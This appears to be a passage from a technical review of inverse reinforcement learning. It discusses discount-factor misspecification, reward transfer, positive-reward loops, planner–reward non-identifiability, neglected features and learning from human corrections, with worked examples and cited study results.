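Even a small change in γ can matter, because v can be any size. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with three states, where an agent can go from the first to the last either directly or through the middle one. Raising the reward for entering the middle state by γ₁x and lowering the reward for leaving it by x doesn't change the value of the detour at γ₁, but changes it by (γ₁ − γ₂)x at γ₂. If γ rises from 0.90 to 0.91 and x is −1,000, the detour gains 10.

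If v always lies between −B and B, the leftover terms change the value of any course of action by at most |γ₂ − γ₁|B/(1 − γ₂). With B = 10, this bound is about 1.1 when the discount factor rises from 0.90 to 0.91, and 90 when it rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

### Using the pair together

A machine should therefore use a learned reward only with the discount factor at which the analyst learned it. A soft-optimal machine that does this and has the demonstrator's λ will reproduce the demonstrator's choices exactly in the original environment, even if the learned γ is wrong.

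A machine that maximises reward instead of copying these choices is less protected against errors in γ. The shaping terms drop out, so each pair that fits the demonstrations ranks policies by the discounted sum of the log-policy reward, λ log π. A small error in γ changes each policy's value only slightly, but it can still change which policy is best.

For example, suppose a person chooses A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. A leads to a second choice between two equally likely options, and B ends the task. With λ = 1, the sums are log 0.6 + γ log 0.5 for A and log 0.4 for B. The machine will choose A if the learned γ is 0.5, but B if it is 0.9.

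Keeping the pair together does not protect against a change in the environment. If the transition probabilities change from P₁ to P₂, the same algebra leaves an extra reward of

γ Σ [P₂(s′|s,a) − P₁(s′|s,a)] v(s′), summing over next states s′

If a diversion sends the machine to a state where v is 10 instead of one where it is 0, then at γ = 0.9 the machine overvalues that move by 9.

A new goal can cause errors even when the environment and γ stay the same. The published transfer results used here concern dynamics and discounting, so the following calculation is new. Suppose an engineer keeps the step rewards learned on one task and adds a bonus p for reaching a new destination x, where the task now ends. Along a path of T steps, the shaping terms add up to v(s₀) − γᵀv(x). On the original task, v was zero at the end, so this total did not depend on the path. At the new destination, the bonus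 is in effect worth p − v(x). If p is 6 and v(x) is 10, that value is −4, and the agent will avoid x.

A network that takes the goal as an input, like the one Fu and colleagues trained, can produce a reward for a new goal without any added prize, but no demonstrations of that goal constrain the reward.

Stronger assumptions about the reward can help with transfer. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a learned reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities considered. For true rewards that depend only on the state, the paper relates transfer to the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities.

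### Which false assumptions are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which false assumptions an analyst can make and still learn an acceptable reward from unlimited data. The looser of its two standards requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the paper's results when γ and the transition probabilities are correct.

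| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Hybrid (softmax of the ordinary Q) | Any, if the real demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong λ |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong λ, and others with no simple description | A wrong λ |

A wrong temperature is therefore harmless in both softmax models, but a wrong γ fails even the looser standard. The proof holds for any model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, and any environment in which actions affect what happens next. Wrong transition probabilities fail in the same way, but a change in where the task starts is harmless.

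Skalse and Abate mention a possible exception, arguing that γ does not affect which policies are optimal if only one transition carries a reward. This is true when moves are deterministic, but it can fail when travel times are uncertain, as in the choice between walking to the post office and taking the bus.

### How large the error can be

The two authors' 2024 study of sensitivity shows that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although in 2022 they had expected that it would give one. To measure the error, they remove the effects of shaping from the learned and true rewards, scale each to the same length, and take half the distance between them. A value of 0 means that the two rewards rank policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that they are unrelated. A small value also limits how much true reward a machine can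 lose by optimising the learned one.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the analyst's γ or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. Small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable when it is estimated from limited data, can also produce a reward with nearly the opposite ranking. The simplest examples involve rewards close to zero, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely. But requiring a minimum reward size does not solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

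*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also considers an analyst who makes no mistakes. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the machine keeps the same γ and environment, the learned reward ranks all policies correctly. If the machine uses a different γ, or if the transition probabilities change in even one state, the largest distance between two rewards that fit the same behaviour is 1, the maximum possible.

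These are worst-case results, and they compare the true and learned rewards at a single γ. A machine that uses the learned reward with the learned γ avoids the extreme errors in the original environment, because v does not affect its ranking. Some transfer to new environments is also possible under extra conditions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives one under which a reward learned from one expert still works after small changes in the transition probabilities.

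### Agents that circle instead of finishing

A common problem in tasks with goals is that the agent wanders instead of finishing. If a loop of states has a positive total reward, an agent with γ = 1 can collect unlimited reward by repeating it, while reaching the goal would end the task and stop the rewards. Even at γ = 0.99, a loop with an average reward of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50, so the agent will keep circling unless finishing gives a higher return.

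Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They studied rewards that people gave directly to a learning agent by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. People tend to reward more than they punish. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total.

In their first test, Knox and Stone used records from 19 people who had each trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb a hill. They fitted a reward model to each person's key presses, then trained new agents on these models at 15 values of γ. With γ = 1, the agents' final performance was the worst possible under all 19 models, as they reached the 400-step limit without climbing the hill. With γ = 0.99, this happened under 18 of them. Under every model, the agents collected more of the modelled reward at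 γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the poor performance was not a failure to learn.

However, the people had trained the original cars at γ = 0, where an agent considers only its immediate reward. They may have pressed the positive key for any move that would help later. Adding up such judgments over many steps would then count the same later benefits more than once.

The second test avoided this mismatch. Forty-two people recruited online each trained a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 cells. Each robot used one of five discount factors throughout. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not, with only 10 and 8 people in those groups. Of the 42 learned reward models, 35 contained a loop with positive total reward, including half of the models from people who had given mostly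 negative reward.

Knox and Stone conclude that low discount factors work best for human-given reward in this kind of task, though they warn that different keys or instructions might change the result. But at a discount factor of γ = 0, the agent can learn which actions people approve of and still be unable to work out a new route to the goal when the usual one is blocked.

Rewards learned from demonstrations can also lead a machine to circle instead of reaching its goal. Around a deterministic loop, shaping at γ₁ adds an average of (1 − γ₁)v per step, which is 1 when v is 10 and γ₁ is 0.9. This doesn't change the best policy at γ₁, but it can make circling the best policy if an engineer raises γ. Before using a learned reward, the engineer can at least check in simulation that the machine reaches its goal.

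### Choosing when several pairs fit

The walker who turns right on 87 per cent of days shows how much predictions for a new task can differ between pairs that fit the same behaviour. As before, λ is 1, lunch at the kiosk is worth 6, and the bridge then closes, adding two steps to the café route. Every pair in the table fits the original behaviour equally well.

| γ | Value of café | Café route minus kiosk route after the closure | Predicted share of café trips |
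|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45.6 | −1.47 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 21.7 | −1.78 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 13.8 | −1.22 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 1.73 | 85% |

An analyst can report this range of predictions. Doing so takes little extra work after computing a profile likelihood, which already fits a reward at each γ. But a range from 14 to 85 per cent is not enough for a machine to decide which route to choose for the walker, and it covers only rewards of the assumed form.

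Many methods pick one reward that fits the demonstrations and plan as though it were the true one. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli call this a best-case approach, because it works if the chosen reward happens to be right. They compare it with two alternatives for planning with new transition probabilities, a new γ or a new limit on costs.

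The cautious alternative is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. At the closed bridge, the café route could lose up to 1.78, when γ is about 0.5. If the analyst considers values of γ up to 0.99, the kiosk route could lose up to 1.73, so the cautious choice is the kiosk. If the analyst allows values up to 1, the kiosk route could lose up to 1.89, so the cautious choice is the café. The decision thus depends on an upper limit for γ, and the demonstrations give no evidence about where to set it. Lazzati and Metelli raise a similar objection to cautious planning over rewards: the feasible set is unbounded, so the analyst must limit it, and the effect of that limit is unclear. They add that the calculation is generally hard and the result can be too conservative.

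The other option is to minimise the average loss, which requires a probability for each pair. If only the pairs with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 are possible, the machine should choose the café when the pair with γ = 0.9 has a probability above 78 per cent. This calculation and the cautious one both treat a unit of λ as equally important under every pair.

When the machine plans at a single γ, it can use the average reward, because the expected return is linear in the reward. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for this average. Averaging the reward alone does not work for pairs with different discount factors, because the return is not linear in γ.

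The choice of probabilities can also introduce a bias. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some optimal policies more likely than others, and they construct alternatives without this bias. The analyst still cannot infer from these alternatives how likely people are to be impatient.

New demonstrations can reduce the disagreement between pairs. If the analyst watches 100 lunches before the bridge closes and 100 afterwards, the standard error of γ is about 0.03, provided the kiosk's value and λ are known and only lunch carries a reward. The closure is informative because pairs that fit the earlier demonstrations predict such different behavior after it.

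*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this idea into an algorithm for choosing which environments to use. The algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment to roughly estimate the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Villin, Freihaut and their co-authors prove that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

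The method requires altering the environment and having a person repeat the task in it. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and does not change with the environment. For environments outside the available set, some error may remain no matter how much data is collected. The tasks have a fixed length and no discounting, so the guarantees do not cover an unknown γ.

An analyst who cannot change the environment can add demonstrators instead, even imperfect ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* keeps only the rewards under which each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour by no more than a set limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set of rewards but never enlarge it, and the set can become accurate even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. The analyst must choose each demonstrator's limit in advance, and a limit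 that is too low can exclude the true reward. The method also takes γ as known, so an analyst unsure of γ would have to repeat it at each plausible value.

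## Whether the learned reward captures what the demonstrator intended

A learned pair can predict a person's choices, even on new tasks, and still misrepresent what the person was trying to do. Suppose a walker turns right at the fork and eats at the café, and an analyst fits a goal-conditioned reward and a γ of 0.9 to this and similar trips. To conclude that the walker wanted the café lunch and was patient enough to walk further for it, the analyst needs five premises:

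1. Lunch at the café was the walker's goal.
2. The walker acted in order to achieve that goal.
3. The walker turned preferences into actions in the way the model assumes.
4. The features of the reward include everything the walker cared about.
5. The fitted pair is the right one among all the pairs that fit.

Each premise can be false even when the model fits the recorded choices perfectly.

### Intended and achieved goals

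Many demonstrations come without a goal label. Researchers who train robots often add one by relabelling, which means treating a state that the trajectory reached as its goal. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that sets out from point A for point B but ends up at point C. Relabelling turns its route into an expert demonstration of how to reach C.

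The relabelled route is useful for learning how to reach C, but it misstates what the demonstrator intended. If a walker sets out for a café, finds it shut and goes home, relabelling would record home as the walker's original goal.

Zhang and colleagues show that treating the outcome an agent reached as its intended goal can reinforce the agent's mistakes. Before training a simulated agent, they biased it towards moving right. Agents trained only to imitate relabelled trajectories kept the bias, because every trip to the right counted as a success at reaching somewhere on the right. Zhang and colleagues' own method also penalises actions that end far from the original goal, and agents trained with it overcame the bias. The method requires the original goal, which is easy to obtain when researchers assign goals to a simulated agent but harder when a person chooses their own.

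A new calculation for the fork example shows that relabelling can also destroy evidence about γ. The walker turns right on 87 per cent of days, which reveals a trade-off between a nearby lunch and a better one further away. If the analyst labels each trip with the place where the walker ate, the walker turns right on every café trip and left on every kiosk trip. The relabelled data no longer show the trade-off, because the walker now seems to pursue two separate goals without hesitation.

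Discarding the failed trips causes a different error. Suppose the analyst knows that the lunches are worth 10 and 6 and that λ is 1, but keeps only the trips that ended in lunch. The bridge then seems to lead to the café every time, and the walker seems to choose it on 86 per cent of days. The estimate of γ falls from 0.90 to 0.82, because the analyst mistakes the effect of risk for impatience.

The simplest remedy is to ask people for their goal before they start, or to assign one and check that they accept it. Otherwise the analyst can infer the goal from the whole route, as Wantlin and colleagues do. Their reward depends on the chance that an action reaches the goal, so a person can receive credit for attempting a risky route that fails.

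### Teaching and personal style

People act differently when they know that someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares people who just do a task with people who show it to someone else. In its model, an observer assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task and uses Bayes' rule to compute P(r|τ), the probability of each reward r given the trajectory τ. A teacher anticipates this and chooses trajectories with probability proportional to P(r|τ)^α, where r is the true reward and a larger α makes the teacher more strongly favor trajectories that lead the observer to r.

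In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. For two of these goals, some routes made the destination clearer than others. People who were demonstrating the task took a clearer route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing it. In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid where they lost points for stepping on tiles of certain colours. Those who were demonstrating deliberately stepped on safe coloured tiles, and they revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

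A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true reward better when people were showing someone the task than when they were only doing it, even though the algorithm assumed they were only doing it. Demonstrations can therefore be more informative when the second premise is partly false. But Ho and colleagues allowed a positive reward only on the goal tile. Without that restriction, the algorithm could have attributed the loops to positive rewards on the coloured tiles.

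Loops can also distort the estimate of γ. If the only reward is at the goal, a two-step loop reduces the reward's discounted value by 19 per cent when γ is 0.9 but by only 2 per cent when γ is 0.99. An analyst who mistakes a lesson for ordinary behaviour may therefore conclude that the teacher is more patient than they are. Asking people whether they were teaching would help the analyst choose the right model.

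People may also pursue a goal in their own style. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, model the reward behind style i as

rᵢ = r₀ + αᵢ × style rewardᵢ

where r₀ is the task reward that everyone shares and αᵢ sets the weight of the style. A penalty keeps the style rewards small, which pushes whatever the styles have in common into r₀.

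Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pole-balancing task with 20 styles and a simulated hopping robot with two. The learned task reward had a correlation with the true one of 0.998 for pole-balancing and 0.943 for hopping. When a standard method fitted a single reward to all the demonstrations, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.89. The test favoured the new method because they had trained the simulated demonstrators on a task reward plus a style bonus, which is the form the method assumes.

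The researchers also asked ten people to guide a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot could hit 83 per cent of the balls. No one knows the true reward in this case, but the learned task reward averaged 1.48 for the original demonstrations and 1.28 after the researchers altered the recordings to show failed returns.

The method requires a style label for each demonstration and assumes that everyone puts the task first. It also cannot separate the task from a preference that all the demonstrators share, so if everyone avoids an awkward wrist position, the learned task includes avoiding it. Because the method gives everyone the same γ, a difference in patience can look like a difference in style.

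### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The hardest premise to defend is that people choose as modeled. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes everything that affects how a person acts on what they want, such as skill, habit, bias and false belief. An analyst who doesn't know the planner has to infer both the planner and the reward from the policy.

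Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove it, they use a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. The table shows five explanations of a walker who always turns right at the fork.

| Planner | Reward | What the walker is like |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises discounted reward with γ = 0.9 | 10 at the café, 6 at the kiosk | Wants the better lunch |
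| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for others | Likes turning right for its own sake |
| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for others | Hates turning right but always does the worst thing |
| Minimises discounted reward with γ = 0.9 | −10 at the café, −6 at the kiosk | Hates both lunches and seeks out the worse one |

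The last explanation is an example of a general rule. Anyone who pursues a reward r with a planner p behaves exactly like someone who has the reward −r and a planner that reverses the reward's sign before applying p. The ambiguity described earlier, one free number per state plus γ, remains even when the analyst knows the demonstrator's planner. If the planner is unknown, the demonstrations don't determine even the sign of the reward.

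More observation can't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation. They also cite a result by Everitt and others about a machine that knows nothing about the true reward. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how likely such a loss is.

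### Why simplicity does not select the true reward

The three explanations in the middle rows of the table are never much more complex than the simplest one that fits the behaviour, so preferring simpler explanations does little to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. If a program produces any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code.

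They then argue that the true explanation is probably more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is, and the policy does not contain that information. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people would have to separate the number's effect from each item's real value, and explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

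This second part of the argument is qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. If the conjecture is wrong, simplicity might rule out the explanation based on pure habit. It still would not determine the sign of the reward, because a program that minimises a reward is about as short as one that maximises it.

The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express operations such as reversing a sign in a short program. They also show that penalising long running times as well as long programs does not solve the problem.

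### Patience as a preference or a bias

The discount factor γ can belong to either the planner or the preferences. If the walker truly cares less about later meals, γ is part of what they want. If they care equally about later meals but give them too little weight when choosing, γ is part of how they plan. Both may be true. Let δ be the factor by which the walker's preferences discount each step, and κ the further factor that comes from the planner. Behaviour depends only on the product:

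γ = δκ

A γ of 0.9 could mean that δ is 0.9 and κ is 1, or that δ is 1 and κ is 0.9, so even knowing γ exactly would not determine δ and κ.

A machine that acts for the walker should respect the preference without copying the bias, so it has to separate the two. The robot that can bring the kiosk lunch in one minute or the café lunch in seven should bring the café lunch if δ is above about 0.92 and the kiosk lunch if δ is lower. An estimate of 0.9 for γ is compatible with δ on either side of that threshold.

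Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the demonstrator's reward or discount factor either. One simple explanation that can fit any behaviour uses a planner that maximises immediate reward, so its γ is zero. Negating the reward and having the planner minimise it instead of maximising it produces the same behaviour with the same γ, so an analyst could have the right γ and a reward with the wrong sign.

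*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) treats short horizons and hyperbolic discounting as biases of the planner. It describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An analyst who instead explains the behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that reward could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

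### Learning the planner as well as the reward

People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share normative assumptions, or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A method cannot learn these beliefs from observation alone, but an analyst can build some of them into it.

Shah and colleagues tested a few such assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. The learned reward could still have the wrong sign, because the person could be minimising it in all of them. They therefore also assumed either that the analyst knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

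The planner is a neural network whose structure resembles repeated Bellman updates. When the rewards for some tasks are known, the method trains the network on those tasks, then holds it fixed while searching for the other rewards. When no rewards are known, the method first trains the network to copy simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues compared these methods on twelve simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids. After each method inferred a reward, they computed the best policy for that reward. The table gives the percentage of the available true reward that this policy collected. The noisy demonstrators choose by the softmax formula. The last column shows results for an exact solver that learns no biases.

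| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes noisy | Learned planner, some known rewards | Learned planner, no known rewards | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Short horizon | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Noisy naive hyperbolic | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
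| Noisy, short horizon | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But for the noise-free demonstrator with a short horizon, it was no better than assuming that the demonstrator was optimal. The exact solver did best on all six noise-free demonstrators, although its model was wrong for most of them. For those demonstrators, the network's approximation errors did more harm than ignoring the bias. The exact solver did badly on most of the noisy demonstrators.

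Most of the success without known rewards came from the assumption that people are close to optimal. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal agents, the average fell from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent. But this version predicted behaviour better, so choosing between the methods by their predictions alone would have favoured the one with the much worse reward. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions in new grids with the walls moved, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version with initial training.

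All these demonstrators were simulated, and each used one planner throughout. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. With goal-labelled demonstrations, an analyst would therefore have to justify assuming the same planner for every goal.

A demonstrator's bias can even help the analyst infer the reward, provided the analyst knows the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so their choice doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

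### Missing and neglected features

The fourth premise fails if the person cares about something the analyst left out. *Goal completion*, an online post about inferring the missing parts of a reward, describes a rocket that has to dock with a space station. The pilots accelerate gently for six turns and brake gently for six, because harder acceleration makes the passengers uncomfortable. A machine whose reward includes only docking and delay would accelerate twice as hard and dock in nine turns. Demonstrations from more starting positions and speeds would not solve the problem, because the machine has no feature for comfort.

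Leaving out the comfort feature can also distort the estimate of γ. If each turn before docking has a reward of −1, taking twelve turns instead of nine lowers the discounted return by 2.7 when γ is 0.99 but only by 0.003 when γ is 0.5. An analyst who fits a soft-optimal model without that feature could therefore attribute the gentle approach to a very low γ.

The post suggests that the machine propose a feature that would explain the difference and ask people whether it matters. Unusual demonstrations can also help. For example, an urgent delivery of medical supplies might show how the pilots weigh injury against discomfort, which their normal flights cannot show because the pilots never accelerate hard enough to injure anyone.

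A person can also neglect a feature that the analyst has included. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was simply too busy to attend to it. In their model, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

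exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), summing over features i

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total amount of feature i along the trajectory τ, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour, just as only δκ does for discounting.

The method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. The robot names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations. The analyst then weights each set of demonstrations more heavily on the features the person was probably attending to.

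Merker and colleagues tested the questions on 12 people with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale with a range of 1. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first acted out what it had learned. Without the weighting, the reward worsened by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature, so the question alone did not produce an improvement. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were not significant.

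The study did not test whether a question can distinguish indifference from neglect. The researchers told all participants beforehand that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. Outside the laboratory, a question about the laptop might lead people to protect it only because the robot had mentioned it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

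Delayed consequences raise the same problem for γ. Someone who leaves a cup where it may fall an hour later might discount the future heavily, or might not have thought about the cup. Asking the demonstrator about the cup would be more informative than watching more demonstrations of the same kind.

### Evidence about an unobserved intention

Even if the first four premises are true, the analyst still has to choose among the pairs of reward and discount factor that fit the demonstrations. Demonstrations with different delays or in changed environments can narrow the choice. But these only provide more behaviour, and Shah and colleagues show that a method can predict new behaviour well with the wrong reward. Evidence other than behaviour would have to come from how people make their decisions, or from what they say and object to.

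Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show that exactly opposite rewards can explain the same action. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that his hand is even stronger. Someone who could inspect her decision procedure might see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but they would first have to know what each part of the procedure represented. That is much harder to work out for a human brain than for a labelled computer program.

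Corrections are easier to collect than demonstrations, and they may reveal preferences that a person's own demonstrations would not, because someone who stops a robot is judging behaviour they did not plan. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026), working with Tesca Fitzgerald, used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

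Wang turned each correction into comparisons between pairs of states or trajectories. For one set, Wang assumed that the person preferred the corrected movement to what the robot had planned. For another, Wang assumed that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they intervened. A neural network then learned a value for each state relative to a possible goal.

Intention cannot be observed directly, so Wang tested the learned values with two indirect tests. The first test used them to infer the task's goal from a correction. Its score measures how far the inferred probabilities are from a target centred on the true goal, so zero is perfect. The second test used them to forecast how many seconds remained before the person would intervene. The table gives results from the runs Wang used to choose between versions of the method.

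| Source of the comparisons | Goal inference error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned movements, compared as wholes | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| Corrected and planned movements, compared step by step | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |

The way people corrected the robot was thus more informative about the goal, while the timing of their interventions better predicted the next one. A model that combined the step-by-step comparisons with the steady decline had the lowest goal inference error in the final comparison, though not significantly lower than models that used only one of the two. Its forecasts were not significantly worse than the best forecasts. It also did about as well on people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

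These tests give limited evidence that the values match what people wanted. Wang trained the values to identify the true goal, so success at goal inference shows that this training carries over to new corrections, but it is not independent evidence that the values are the person's own. The forecasts are further from the training target, but a second network made them and could rely on any pattern that tends to precede an intervention. A more direct test would be whether a robot that acts on these values needs fewer corrections, which Wang leaves to future work.

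The study also uses the symbol γ, but for a decay factor that reduces the weight of older values when the network forecasts an intervention. Wang tried 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and chose 1.0, which applies no decay, because it gave the lowest or nearly the lowest error for most models. Since this factor weights past values rather than future rewards, choosing 1.0 is not evidence that the participants were perfectly patient.

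Corrections might still help to show whether a learned discount factor is a preference or a bias. Suppose the robot brings the walker the kiosk lunch and explains that the café lunch would have taken six minutes longer. A walker who prefers to eat sooner should be satisfied, while one who had not thought that far ahead might object. To use the objection, the analyst must make another normative assumption, that the walker's judgement after the explanation counts for more than the original choice. Such judgements can be unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions.
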